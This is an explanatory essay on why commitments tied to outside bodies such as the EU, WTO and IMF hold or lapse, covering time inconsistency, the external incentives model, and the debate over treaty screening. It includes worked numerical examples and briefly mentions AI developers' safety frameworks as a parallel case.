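# Why commitments tied to outside standards last or lapse: governments, companies and AI developers

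## What it means to tie a commitment to an outside standard

Governments and companies often tie a promise to an external anchor, which is an outside body, treaty, contract or law, so that breaking the promise has worse consequences for them. A state reforms its courts to join the European Union (EU), a finance ministry cuts its deficit so that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) keeps lending, and a furniture maker changes suppliers to keep a certificate that retailers ask for. Most anchors work through conditionality, which means making a reward depend on meeting stated conditions. For states, the reward is often membership of an international organisation. Accession is the process by which a state joins such an organisation and takes on its rules.

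Economists and political scientists have studied these arrangements for decades, mainly in trade and lending. Much of their work starts from a problem called time inconsistency.

### Why a good promise may not hold

A promise is time-inconsistent when the action that was best to announce is no longer the best one to carry out, because other people have meanwhile acted on the announcement. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the problem its general form. In one of its examples, society would be better off if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain. A government that could bind itself never to build dams and levees there would keep people away. But once the houses are built, the government's best remaining option is to protect them. People know this, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the levees.

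The formal version needs only two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in each period, x₁ and x₂ the decisions of private people, and S the welfare of society, which depends on all four. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on the policy they expect later: x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂). Their later decision is x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A government that waits until the second period treats x₁ as settled, and picks π₂ so that

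(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government choosing the best plan from the start would add a further term to the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

This term measures how the later policy changes what people do earlier, and what that change is worth. The government that waits ignores it because by then nobody can change x₁. The two choices are the same only if this term is zero.

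The problem arises even though Kydland and Prescott's policymaker acts in good faith and weighs the whole future at every step. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising the result was, because it holds even in a society of identical households with no conflicts of interest.

Suppose a government invites a foreign company to build a factory that will run on imported parts, and promises to keep the tariff on those parts at 5 per cent. The factory costs $100 million. At the low tariff it will earn $120 million over its life, and the country will gain $50 million in wages and taxes. Once the factory is built, the government can raise the tariff to 25 per cent. The factory's earnings then fall to $85 million, and the country's gain rises to $75 million. The company loses $35 million while the country gains only $25 million more, because the factory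 produces less when parts are more expensive. The company will still stay, since it could sell the buildings and machines for only $40 million.

| Outcome ($ million) | Company's profit | Country's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No factory | 0 | 0 |
| Factory, low tariff | 20 | 50 |
| Factory, high tariff | −15 | 75 |

Once the factory is open, the government compares 75 with 50 and raises the tariff. The company's managers can make the same comparison beforehand. They stay away because they expect to lose $15 million, and the country gets nothing, although both sides would have preferred the outcome in the middle row. Even if the minister is sincere, the managers must still ask what she or her successor will want in five years.

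Investors have reason to think like this. Büthe and Milner, in *The Politics of Foreign Direct Investment into Developing Countries* (2008), note that governments now rarely seize foreign assets outright. The usual danger is that a government will change taxes, tariffs, fees or regulations, or enforce the law selectively, after the investor has put in money it cannot fully recover.

There is some direct evidence that timing changes what governments do. Staiger and Tabellini (1991), in *Rules versus Discretion in Trade Policy*, compared two kinds of American tariff decision. Under the "escape clause" of the Trade Act of 1974, the government could grant protection case by case and could easily reconsider after producers had made their choices. It had much less room to reconsider in the Tokyo Round, a set of world trade negotiations in which it had to settle which goods to exempt from a general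 formula for tariff cuts. Staiger and Tabellini found that the degree of discretion measurably affected the decisions. The study covered only two procedures in one country, but it tested actual decisions at a time when the literature was almost entirely theoretical.

Fear of a broken promise keeps investment out of the imagined factory, but expected favours can also draw too much investment into an industry. *A Political-Economy Theory of Trade Agreements* (Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare, 2005) models owners of capital who expect the government to protect their industry from imports and so invest too much in it. Their lobby later pays the government, through political contributions, for the harm the tariff does from then on, but nobody pays it for the capital already misallocated. A government content to sell protection may therefore still want a treaty that limits how much it can sell. In the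 model, it prefers a ceiling on tariffs, which leaves it free to set lower ones and so keeps the lobby paying.

### What an outside body can add

A government can try to bind itself through domestic reforms, such as the central bank reforms of the 1990s, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) traces to the two economists' line of research. But whoever makes a purely domestic promise can usually undo it. Tang and Wei (2008) argue in *The Value of Making Commitments Externally* that a government can reverse on its own a reform it announced on its own, but that reversing one it has written into a treaty is much harder.

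The extra cost may be a penalty. Suppose the government in the example has put its tariff promise into a trade agreement, and its partners will respond to a breach with sanctions worth $30 million. Raising the tariff now yields 75 − 30 = 45, which is less than 50, so the government keeps its promise and the company builds. The World Trade Organization (WTO) works partly this way, since its dispute panels can authorise sanctions against a member that breaks the rules.

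A penalty deters little if nobody notices the breach. If the partners catch a disguised tariff only half the time, the expected penalty drops to $15 million, and cheating pays again ($60 million against $50 million). With these numbers, they would have to catch more than five breaches in six to make cheating unprofitable, so a monitor is valuable. WTO staff publish regular reviews of each member's economic policies, and Büthe and Milner point out that other governments, and companies with money at risk, also do much of the monitoring.

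Like penalties, rewards can give a government a reason to keep its promise, depending on when they are paid. If a lender pays $30 million on the day of signing, the government has no added reason to keep the tariff low, because it has the money either way. But if the lender waits to pay until the tariff has stayed low for the life of the factory, keeping the promise is worth $80 million to the government, compared with $75 million for breaking it.

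Finally, an outside commitment can build domestic support for keeping it. Trade agreements are reciprocal, so exporters who benefit from low tariffs abroad have a reason to want their own government to comply, even if they don't care about the tariff on factory parts. Tang and Wei describe reform-minded governments using the benefits of membership, or of a loan, to win the support of groups that had opposed the reform. A treaty also gives critics a public text to cite when the government departs from it.

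Foreign direct investment (money that foreign companies put into lasting control of a business) offers some evidence of whether investors trust these commitments. Büthe and Milner examined it in 122 developing countries from 1970 to 2000. Countries drew more investment, relative to the size of their economies, when they belonged to the WTO or its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and when they had signed more trade agreements with smaller groups of partners. The effects were modest, with an increase of one standard deviation in either measure associated with a rise in investment of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The relationship held when Büthe and Milner allowed for the possibility that growing investment leads countries to sign agreements, but access to larger markets could explain part of it without any gain in trust. Their *Foreign direct investment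 and institutional diversity in trade agreements* (2014), which extended the data to 2007, provides more direct evidence about trust, because it found that agreements with stronger commitment mechanisms drew more investment than agreements with weaker ones.

A bad policy tied to an outside standard is as hard to abandon as a good one. The outsiders who write the conditions may misjudge what a country needs or put their own interests first. Tang and Wei cite the economists Robert Barro and Jong-Wha Lee, who found that joining IMF programmes did not generally improve a country's growth and may have reduced it.

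### The parties and the three moments

Nearly every such arrangement involves four kinds of party: the one bound by the commitment, the one that sets the standard, the one that checks compliance, and the groups inside the country or company that stand to gain or lose. These groups include exporters, protected industries, civil servants, shareholders and staff. The roles can overlap. In the WTO, for example, existing members write the terms for a newcomer and also bring any later complaints against it.

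The trade agreement that the United States and Vietnam brought into force in late 2001 shows what each party does. The United States cut its average tariff on Vietnamese goods from 40 to 4 per cent. Vietnam undertook to liberalise many of its laws and procedures over ten years. Foreign companies answered surveys on its progress, and the results went into published reports. Büthe and Milner report that investment by American multinationals through their Asian headquarters grew by 27 per cent a year from 2002 to 2004, against about 3 per cent a year from 1996 to 2001. Among multinationals from other countries, 43 per cent named the agreement as a reason for investing. A before-and-after comparison in one country cannot exclude other causes, but the 43 per cent figure suggests that the agreement influenced even companies whose home governments had not signed it.

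Timing matters as much as who is involved. The outside body can withhold the reward until the candidate joins, the lender transfers the money or the auditor issues the certificate. After that, the party that made the promise has the reward, and whatever keeps it to its word must come from somewhere else.

In the factory example, suppose the lender pays its $30 million halfway through the factory's life. The government keeps the tariff low until then, but after the payment it can raise the tariff for the remaining years and gain another $12.5 million at no cost. The company may foresee this and build anyway, because it still makes a profit of $2.5 million if the tariff stays low for only half the factory's life. The arrangement then brings in the investment even though the promise lapses. Durability means how much of the promised conduct continues after the outside body has paid.

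The last period does not always begin on the day a country joins. Tang and Wei contrast the WTO, whose terms bind a country for as long as it remains a member, with IMF programmes, after which a government may reverse the reforms. A WTO member keeps receiving access to foreign markets every year and could lose part of it, whereas an IMF loan ends.

### Formal compliance and changed practice

Formal compliance means adopting the required law or document, whether or not practice changes. A parliament may pass a competition act but never fund the office that should enforce it, and a company may write a safety manual that its managers do not read. Outside bodies tend to accept formal compliance because checking a text is easier than observing conduct.

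A government's policies can differ sharply from its commitments. *Services Policies in Transition Economies* compares what 16 formerly communist countries promised under the WTO's agreement on services with the policies they followed. The countries that had made deeper commitments tended to have worse policies, as judged by private businesses. One harmless explanation is that countries preparing to join the EU were bound more strongly by that process and had little need for the WTO agreement. But many countries in the sample were not EU candidates. For them, the more likely reason is that their markets were small, so no trading partner had much to gain by enforcing their commitments.

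### The arrangements

EU accession has the most demanding requirements. A candidate must show that it has stable democratic institutions, a working market economy and the ability to apply the EU's whole body of law. It negotiates subject by subject, the European Commission reports on its progress, and every member state must consent before it can join. Members get access to the common market, a share of the EU budget and a vote.

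The conditions for joining the WTO are narrower, though they go well beyond tariffs. Existing members may insist that an applicant end state monopolies, publish its rules or protect patents better. For countries that joined between 1995 and 2001, Tang and Wei report a median wait of 71 months between application and entry. Until the end of 1994, former colonies of GATT members could join the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, with little more than a notification.

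The IMF lends to governments that are running short of foreign currency. It pays in instalments and attaches conditions, such as a tax reform or a limit on the deficit. If the government doesn't meet them, the Fund can withhold the next payment. The programme lasts a few years, and when it ends the Fund loses most of its influence over the government's policy.

In private certification, a non-governmental body writes a standard, for example on forestry or factory safety, and an auditor inspects companies that want to show they meet it. Certification benefits companies because some customers prefer or insist on it. Companies join by choice, can leave by letting the certificate expire, and commonly pay the auditor themselves.

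In a settlement with a regulator or prosecutor, a company accused of wrongdoing agrees to change its conduct, and often to pay a fine, in return for having the case closed or suspended. Many settlements run for a fixed term, sometimes with an independent monitor inside the company. A breach can revive the original charges or bring new penalties.

The same problem arises with developers of the most capable AI systems. They promise safeguards in published policies, called "safety frameworks", well before keeping those promises could mean holding back a finished model while rivals sell theirs.

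## When a conditional reward is enough to produce compliance

A government that reforms to join the EU bears the burden of those reforms years before it becomes a member, with no guarantee that the EU will admit it. The external incentives model is a theory of when such a government will reform anyway. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2005) set it out in a book on formerly communist Central and Eastern Europe. They restated it in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (2017) and compared it with newer cases.

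In the model, the EU bargains with a candidate government by setting conditions and offering a reward, which may be technical help, money or full membership. The government accepts if it expects to gain more from the reward than it loses by making the reforms. If the government falls short, the EU normally withholds the reward and adds no further punishment.

Governments will do more for a large reward, such as membership, than for a small one, such as a looser association agreement. They will also do more for a reward that comes soon, because few will accept heavy losses now for something their successors may receive. The conditions should be clear, because when they are vague, governments delay, do too little or carry out the wrong reform.

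Another factor is credibility, meaning whether the government believes the promise that it will get the reward if it meets the conditions and the threat that it will lose the reward if it does not.

The government weighs all this against its adoption cost, which is the money, votes or power that those who must carry out a condition would lose by meeting it. A reform may lose the government an election or a coalition partner, or hurt a veto player, meaning a person or institution whose consent the government needs to change a rule. Or the government may be willing but lack the staff and money to do what it has promised.

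### The model as a formula

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier state their model in words. The formula below restates it in symbols, with invented numbers. Let B be the value of the reward and C the adoption cost. Let p be the chance that the government gets the reward if it complies, and q the chance that it gets the reward if it doesn't. The reward arrives after t years, and d is the yearly discount factor, so a reward due next year is worth d times as much as the same reward today.

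A government that complies pays C now and expects a reward worth p × d^t × B. If it does not comply, it pays nothing and expects q × d^t × B. It therefore complies if

(p − q) × d^t × B > C.

Suppose that B is 100, C is 40 and d is 0.9. If a government trusts the EU (p = 0.9, q = 0.1) and expects to wait three years, the expected gain from complying is 0.8 × 0.729 × 100, or about 58. That exceeds 40, so it complies. Another government puts its chances at 0.5 with reform and 0.2 without, and expects to wait ten years. The same calculation gives about 10, so it does not comply.

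| Situation | p | q | Years | Value of complying | Complies at a cost of 40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted EU, short wait | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3 | 58 | Yes |
| Trusted EU, long wait | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 28 | No |
| Doubtful EU, short wait | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 | 22 | No |
| Doubtful EU, long wait | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | No |

Either the delay or the doubt alone is enough to stop the reform. Even a government with complete confidence in the EU (p = 1, q = 0) would refuse to wait ten years, because the reward would be worth only about 35 to it today. A government with the confidence shown in the table's first row would wait at most about six and a half years.

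Clarity affects p and q rather than having a separate symbol. Vague conditions lower p, since a government may carry out the wrong reform and receive no reward. They may also raise q if they let a government present a partial reform as a complete one.

The formula treats the government as a single person, so it leaves out veto players. A country may gain 100 from membership while a small coalition party expects to gain 5 and lose 15. If the government cannot survive without that party, the reform fails even though the country as a whole would benefit. Strictly, the condition has to hold for each veto player separately, using that player's own gains and losses.

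A government can also lower C by changing the law and little else. Bruin (2026), in *De Jure Compliance, De Facto Resistance*, argues that elites in today's candidate states do this, satisfying the EU on paper while keeping control of key institutions. If the EU rewards formal compliance, the inequality holds even though practice doesn't change.

### Why the promise and the threat pull against each other

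The EU's threat to refuse membership is credible largely because of its bargaining power. The EU can easily turn a country away if it would gain little from admitting that country and the country has nowhere else to go. The candidates of the 1990s had few alternatives, and *Conditionality and Compliance in the EU's Eastward Enlargement* (Hughes, Sasse and Gordon, 2004) notes that this reinforced a widespread perception that the EU held the power. But candidates that know the EU does not need them also have reason to doubt that it will admit them once they comply.

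The government of a large country on an exposed border, which the EU wants as a member for its own security, might put its chance of entry at 0.95 if it reforms and 0.5 if it does not. The government of a small, poor country that the EU hardly needs might put its chances at 0.5 and 0.05. In both cases p − q is 0.45, and with a three-year wait complying is worth about 33. If reforming means losing 40, neither government will do it. The first expects to have a fair chance of entry without reforming, while the second fears that it will reform and still not be admitted.

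The EU also becomes less likely to reject a candidate as negotiations go on, because it has spent money and effort preparing the country for membership. In *Compliance in the EU enlargement process*, Steunenberg and Dimitrova analysed accession as a bargaining game and found that candidates have an incentive to stop cooperating once they know the date of entry. In their analysis, the EU's influence drops sharply when it sets the date, regardless of conditions inside the country. A shorter wait for membership therefore encourages compliance only while the EU can still refuse entry.

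Consistency can strengthen both the promise of a reward and the threat to withhold it, which greater power alone cannot do. If the member states and the EU's institutions agree on the conditions and apply them equally to every candidate, governments have reason to believe that they will be rewarded if, and only if, they reform.

### The entrants of 2004 and 2007

Twelve countries joined the EU in 2004 and 2007, ten of them formerly communist. *Governance by Conditionality* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2004) draws together case studies of how Central and Eastern European countries adopted EU rules in many policy areas. It finds that the external incentives model best explains the pattern. Governments adopted EU rules selectively until the EU offered them membership, and then the conditions for joining became the main reason for reform.

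The studies also found that how much complying would hurt a government politically mattered mainly for the EU's democratic conditions. For the acquis, the EU's body of common law, the clarity of the conditions mattered more. This makes sense because a rule that makes the courts or the state broadcaster independent may threaten a prime minister, while a rule on food labels seldom does.

All of these countries eventually joined the EU, so they provide few lasting failures to compare with the successes. Governments that resisted the EU's demands make a better test. Schimmelfennig, Engert and Knobel (2003), in *Costs, Commitment and Compliance*, compared three "hard cases": Latvia, Turkey, and Slovakia under Vladimír Mečiar, its prime minister for most of the period from 1993 to 1998. They found that the EU's offer worked when a government could comply without losing too much political power.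 They also found that public criticism and pressure from cross-border groups did not work.

In Latvia, the main dispute was over citizenship for the large Russian-speaking minority, many of whom had none after independence. Nationalist parties opposed easier naturalisation, but allowing it did not threaten the government's survival the way free political competition threatened Mečiar's. Parliament relaxed the rules in 1998, and voters upheld the change in a referendum.

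Mečiar's hold on power depended on the practices that the EU wanted him to give up. He kept them even after the EU left Slovakia out of the first group of countries to begin negotiations. A new coalition took office after the 1998 election, made the reforms and led the country towards membership. The EU had offered both governments the same reward, but complying threatened the second government's hold on power much less.

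Slovakia's new leaders may also have believed in liberal democracy, so a change of conviction would explain their behaviour equally well. *Europäisierung in Osteuropa* (Schimmelfennig, Engert and Knobel, 2003) helps to separate the effect of conviction from that of the risk of losing power. It compares Estonia, Latvia, Slovakia and Yugoslavia, and examines how far each country's political culture already shared the EU's norms. Shared norms mainly influenced how governments argued with the EU, while their actions depended on how much power they stood to lose.

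*Strategic Calculation and International Socialization* claims that the countries that initially violated liberal norms would not have kept to them without the conditions set by the EU and NATO, the Western military alliance. But these conditions produced no lasting compliance under anti-liberal regimes. Because the claim covers both organisations together, it doesn't show how much the EU's offer would have achieved alone.

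Turkey is the most disputed of the three. The EU made it an official candidate in 1999, and the Justice and Development Party (AKP) won power in 2002 and passed a series of democratic reforms. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier attribute the reforms to the more credible prospect of membership and the party's own interest in weakening the secular establishment that had long dominated the state. Saatcioglu argues that the party did not believe the reforms would bring membership and passed them partly to please voters who wanted to join the EU and religious supporters who hoped for more religious freedom.

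In both accounts, reform helped the AKP at home. If C is negative, a government will reform even when it doubts the promise. But the AKP's electoral motive may still have depended on the EU, because pro-European voters had less reason to reward reforms once membership looked out of reach. After 2005 the reforms narrowed to areas that suited the government, and since 2010 the dominant trend has been reversal.

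### Weaker results in Southeast Europe

The EU promised the Western Balkan states and Turkey membership, the same reward it had given the earlier candidates. Its threat to withhold membership was at least as believable in the Balkans as it had been with those candidates. In 2016, the EU accounted for almost 75 per cent of the region's trade, while the region supplied only about 1 per cent of EU imports. China and Russia each accounted for about 5 per cent of the region's trade and could not easily replace the EU as a partner.

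But the promise had become much weaker. In a survey of EU citizens in autumn 2015, 51 per cent opposed further enlargement. France had changed its constitution to require approval by referendum for any new member after Croatia, unless more than 60 per cent of parliament voted in favour. Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, announced that no country would join during his 2014 to 2019 term. He was right, since no candidate was close to ready, but their governments could read the announcement as another sign of reluctance.

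Compliance was also harder for these countries. Most were poorer than the earlier entrants and had weaker administrations, and several had recently been at war. The EU asked them to hand over war-crimes suspects and settle disputes with neighbours, both of which could be politically damaging at home. It had meanwhile made its conditions more precise, especially on courts and the rule of law. If the clarity of the conditions were decisive, results should have improved.

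The region's average rating from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties, rose until 2009, then stagnated, and fell from 2013. Measures of how well governments ran their administrations improved more steadily. One possible explanation is that a ruling party can usually make its tax office more efficient without giving up control of the courts.

Macedonia applied for EU membership in 2004, became a candidate in 2005 and passed many laws to match the EU's. The European Commission repeatedly recommended starting negotiations, but from 2009 Greece blocked them because it objected to the country's name. Reform slowed after 2010. It picked up briefly in 2012 and 2013, when a new round of talks seemed likely to get past the dispute, and then slowed again. The government later took the political risk of renaming the country North Macedonia, but by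 October 2019 the member states had still not agreed to open negotiations.

When the EU offered a definite reward in the near future, governments met even difficult demands. It made the start of Croatia's membership negotiations depend on the arrest of Ante Gotovina, a general accused of war crimes and later acquitted on appeal, and Croatia cooperated with the international tribunal. As the negotiations neared their end, Croatia arrested a former prime minister from the governing party in a corruption case. Serbia entered a dialogue with Kosovo after the EU made clear in 2011 that refusing would block Serbia's progress toward membership.

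The formula shows why such smaller rewards can work. A reward of 50 that is due in one year and depends almost entirely on compliance (p = 0.95, q = 0.05) is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 50, or 40.5. That is just enough to cover a cost of 40, which full membership in ten years could not cover.

In 2019, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier concluded that credibility was the only one of their conditions that fully matched the pattern of compliance. *Dynamics of Eastern Europeanisation and the Impact of Membership Credibility*, which traced the region's candidates from 1998 to 2012, also identifies credibility as an important factor in the uneven progress between rounds of enlargement.

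The match between credibility and compliance is limited evidence, because the 2017 paper sorted the evidence into only four groups, two of which concern members after entry. Both groups that failed to comply had high domestic costs as well as low credibility, and a comparison of so few cases can barely separate the two causes. The changes within Macedonia and Croatia are better evidence, because a country's costs change less from year to year than its prospects of membership.

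### The eastern neighbours

For most of the past two decades, the EU offered its eastern neighbours closer ties without promising them membership. In *The External Incentives Model Embedded*, Buscaneanu and Li (2023) tested the model on Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine. They combined case comparisons with a statistical analysis of the countries over time, separating the burden of transforming a political system from the burden of adopting regulations.

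Higher transformation costs were associated with lower levels of democracy. Democracy tended to become more secure where the benefits of change outweighed the costs. Earlier work by Buscaneanu, in *Domestic facilitators and impediments to EU democracy promotion in its Eastern neighbourhood*, found that the differences between the five regimes did not match their economic development and corresponded more closely to the design of their political institutions.

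These results extend the model to places where the reward was smaller, but they come from only five countries. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because a country that has already become more democratic has less left to change and can comply more easily.

TU Dresden's *"Ends" that Do Not End* (2023), a summary of the research, attributes much of the difficulty of complying to informal institutions. These are the unwritten rules by which people get things done, such as patronage or the exchange of favours. They are hard to change, so an outside body that considers only how hard it is to pass new laws will underestimate how much it is asking for.

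### Persuasion and copying

Governments may adopt outside rules without being offered a reward or threatened. In what political scientists call social learning, officials come to accept a rule as right because they respect the body behind it and consider its rules legitimate. In lesson-drawing, a government unhappy with its own policy copies one that has worked elsewhere.

The best evidence for these explanations comes from periods when the EU had little to offer or withhold. Most of the new members kept complying with EU market law after entry, often better than older members did, although the model predicted that their compliance would decline. In Turkey, some alignment with EU policy continued after 2005 through networks of officials, even as the prospect of membership faded.

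Persuasion may also explain why the EU made a credible promise in the first place. The model takes the reward as given. In other work, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier argue that some of the EU's conditions and rewards came from its liberal-democratic norms and a sense of special responsibility towards Central and Eastern Europe. A purely self-interested EU with so much bargaining power would have found it harder to convince anyone that it would deliver the reward. The incentives that worked so well in 2004 may therefore have depended partly on beliefs outside the model.

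The main argument that rewards mattered more than persuasion is the timing of reform. Rule adoption spread after the EU offered membership, although its democratic norms had been public long before. In Latvia, Slovakia and Turkey, social pressure achieved little until a government could comply without too much political risk. But researchers chose those countries because their governments were resisting, so persuasion was least likely to work there. These cases show that a reward can work where persuasion has failed, but not how often persuasion made a reward unnecessary elsewhere. Countries that already wanted the rules may also have been the first to apply, a selection problem that affects most studies of membership.

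After a government has adopted a reform, it is hard to tell whether it acted from conviction or because it had little to lose. A government that believes in independent courts feels it gives up little by creating them. If researchers then record that it had little to lose, the model will appear to explain a reform that the government would have made anyway. To avoid this, they have to estimate the potential losses beforehand, for instance by asking whether the government would lose its majority over a reform.

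Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier now share some of these doubts about their model. They originally assumed that EU conditions were always a burden on governments, because governments would otherwise have made the reforms already. They now accept that a government may welcome the conditions as a way to overcome opponents at home. *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (Sedelmeier 2019), the published version of their 2017 paper, acknowledges two further limits. The model's conditions are so abstract that researchers must specify them for each setting before testing them. The model also starts from generally favourable background circumstances without saying exactly what they were.

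Compliance probably depended partly on having a working state. Bosnia and Herzegovina and Kosovo were still struggling with basic questions of statehood when the EU set its conditions. The criteria for building state institutions were unclear, and other international bodies were also making demands. Bosnia and Kosovo both remained at the bottom of the region's rankings for democracy and government capacity.

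## Whether joining changes behaviour or only sorts the willing from the unwilling

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign. This may be because treaties change their behaviour, because the treaties require little, or because only governments already willing to comply sign them. Governments that lose little by complying have the least reason to stay out.

Suppose 100 countries could join a treaty against a certain kind of currency control. Forty would never use the control anyway, and the other 60 would. All 40 join, along with ten of the 60, and membership persuades five of those ten to give up the control. Now 45 of the 50 members comply, or 90 per cent, while none of the 50 outsiders do. Comparing the two groups would overstate the treaty's effect, because it changed the conduct of only five of the 50 members. But those five were half of the members that would otherwise have used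 the control, so a treaty can both attract countries that already comply and change the behaviour of others.

### Agreements that ask for little

By the early 1990s several legal scholars and political scientists, among them Abram and Antonia Chayes, had concluded that states generally comply with treaties even though they rarely punish one another for breaches. These scholars attributed most breaches to vague texts, weak administrative capacity and unforeseen events, and recommended advice and assistance over sanctions.

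Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that governments usually comply with treaties, but not that enforcement is therefore unimportant. They imagine a school board member who compares concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 per cent. She hears few mistakes in either district and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose what to promise, and seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

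The counterpart of a piece's difficulty is a treaty's depth, which Downs and his co-authors define as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries agree to cut tariffs, and each can gain for a while by cheating. Let G be what a country gains from one period of cheating, and L what it loses in each later period in which both return to high tariffs. With a discount factor d, the threat of T periods of punishment deters cheating if

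G ≤ L × (d + d² + … + dᵀ).

As the agreed cut gets larger, G grows faster than L, so deeper treaties need longer punishments. In their example, where tariffs start at 100 per cent and d is 0.95, two periods of punishment are enough to support a tariff cut of 5 per cent. Even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the sum in brackets never exceeds 19.

Many treaties with little enforcement require little change in behaviour. The first agreement to limit American and Soviet nuclear missiles froze the number of land-based launchers near its existing level, and its successor, SALT II, allowed total warheads to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Under the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, most of the early cuts in emissions came before ratification. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required more, and its signatories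 broke it. The United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and one Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent over its announced size.

In trade, enforcement became stronger as commitments became deeper. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. When members agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers, they also set up the WTO, where only a unanimous vote can block a ruling. This fits the argument of Downs and colleagues, but it doesn't show that members would have broken the new rules under the old procedure.

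Their measure of depth also depends on a guess about what states would have done anyway. They suggest that the collapse of the Soviet system might have produced the deep weapons cuts at the end of the Cold War even without the arms treaties, which had little enforcement. By contrast, some companies and governments may have made the early cuts under the Montreal Protocol because they saw the treaty coming.

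### The dispute over the IMF's currency rule

Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty requires a government to let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other current bills. Members decide when to accept the article, and many have waited decades. Once they accept, they can never withdraw. The IMF pays no direct reward for accepting and rarely punishes a breach, so if acceptance changes behaviour, something other than the IMF's money must explain it.

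Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that the explanation is reputation. A government that accepts Article VIII tells traders and investors what to expect, and they can take their business elsewhere if it breaks its word. She found that, among countries that had accepted the article, a large rise in breaches within the region (two standard deviations) increased a country's predicted chance of a breach by 62 percentage points. Investors cannot easily shun a whole region, so a government loses less by breaking the rule when its neighbours do too. But neighbours also suffer the same economic shocks, and Simmons could control for only some of them.

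Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed data covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the IMF's Article VIII restricted payments in 26 per cent of years, and the others in 76 per cent. After adjusting for measurable differences such as currency reserves and economic growth, she estimated the effect of acceptance at up to 27 percentage points.

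Much of that gap existed before countries signed. Among those that later signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the last four years before signing. IMF staff usually urged a government to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions. Even many years before signing, eventual signatories behaved better than countries that never signed.

Adjusting for reserves and growth cannot remove a difference that nobody has measured, such as a finance minister's belief in open markets. Von Stein therefore modelled the decision to sign together with the decision to restrict:

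tendency to sign = θ + wγ + μ

tendency to restrict = α + xβ + ε

Here θ and α are baselines, w and x are measured features of the country, γ and β are their weights, and μ and ε capture unmeasured factors. If a belief in open markets raises μ and lowers ε, the two are negatively correlated, and in an ordinary comparison the belief's effect appears to be the treaty's. Von Stein estimated the second equation separately for signatories and non-signatories. The correlation was −0.53 for signatories and −0.34 for non-signatories, though the second estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

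After this correction, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. She calculated that selection accounted for 31 to 95 per cent of the standard method's estimated effect, depending on how long ago the country had last restricted payments.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty that constrains governments should also screen them, because a government that expects to be penalised for breaking a promise will hesitate to make it. They also argued that governments may improve their policies before signing because they intend to sign, in which case the treaty caused part of the earlier improvement. Von Stein had anticipated this argument. She reasoned that governments protecting a future reputation should not have relapsed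 after signing, yet restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years later.

Their statistical objections were more damaging. Von Stein's model included a variable that was switched on only for countries that had already signed. Because this variable predicted signing perfectly, the model has no valid estimates, although some software still reports numbers. Simmons and Hopkins then changed one assumption at a time. In their replication, removing the correction for unmeasured differences raised the first-year effect only from about 10 to 14 points. Most of the fall from 27 to about 10 points came from other choices, especially her adjustment for the time since a country's last restriction.

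They preferred matching, which pairs each signatory with a similar country that did not sign. They found close matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, drawing on 1,634 possible comparison periods. The countries in each pair had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 to 43.

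Matching avoids von Stein's assumptions about how unmeasured influences are distributed, but it works only if no such influence remains after the pairing, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge. They looked for visible signs of political will, such as open capital markets and GATT membership, but these can capture only part of it. In one of their matched samples, about two-thirds of the signatories still had restrictions the year before signing, so these countries had more left to change than most. Von Stein's figure instead estimates the effect signing would have on an average country that had not signed, which could be smaller.

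### Hard and easy routes into the WTO

Colonial history helps somewhat with the selection problem in trade, because applicants could not choose it. Former colonies could join the GATT almost automatically, while other countries had to negotiate their entry. If joining only revealed which governments already wanted to reform, the route open to a country should have made little difference.

Tang and Wei compared countries that joined between 1990 and 2001 with other developing countries, using data from 1981 to 2003. They excluded OPEC's oil exporters. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in growth among countries that joined with the change over the same years among those that did not.

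| Outcome after joining | Negotiated entry | Near-automatic entry |
|---|---|---|
| Share of countries growing faster than before | 72% | 47% |
| Share of countries investing more than before | 59% | 38% |
| Estimated rise in the ratio of investment to national income, third year | 18% | 3% (not distinguishable from zero) |

In countries that had to negotiate their entry, growth rose around the time they joined and stayed higher for about five years. Tang and Wei estimate that this left their economies permanently about 20 per cent larger. They found no reliable gain for countries that entered automatically.

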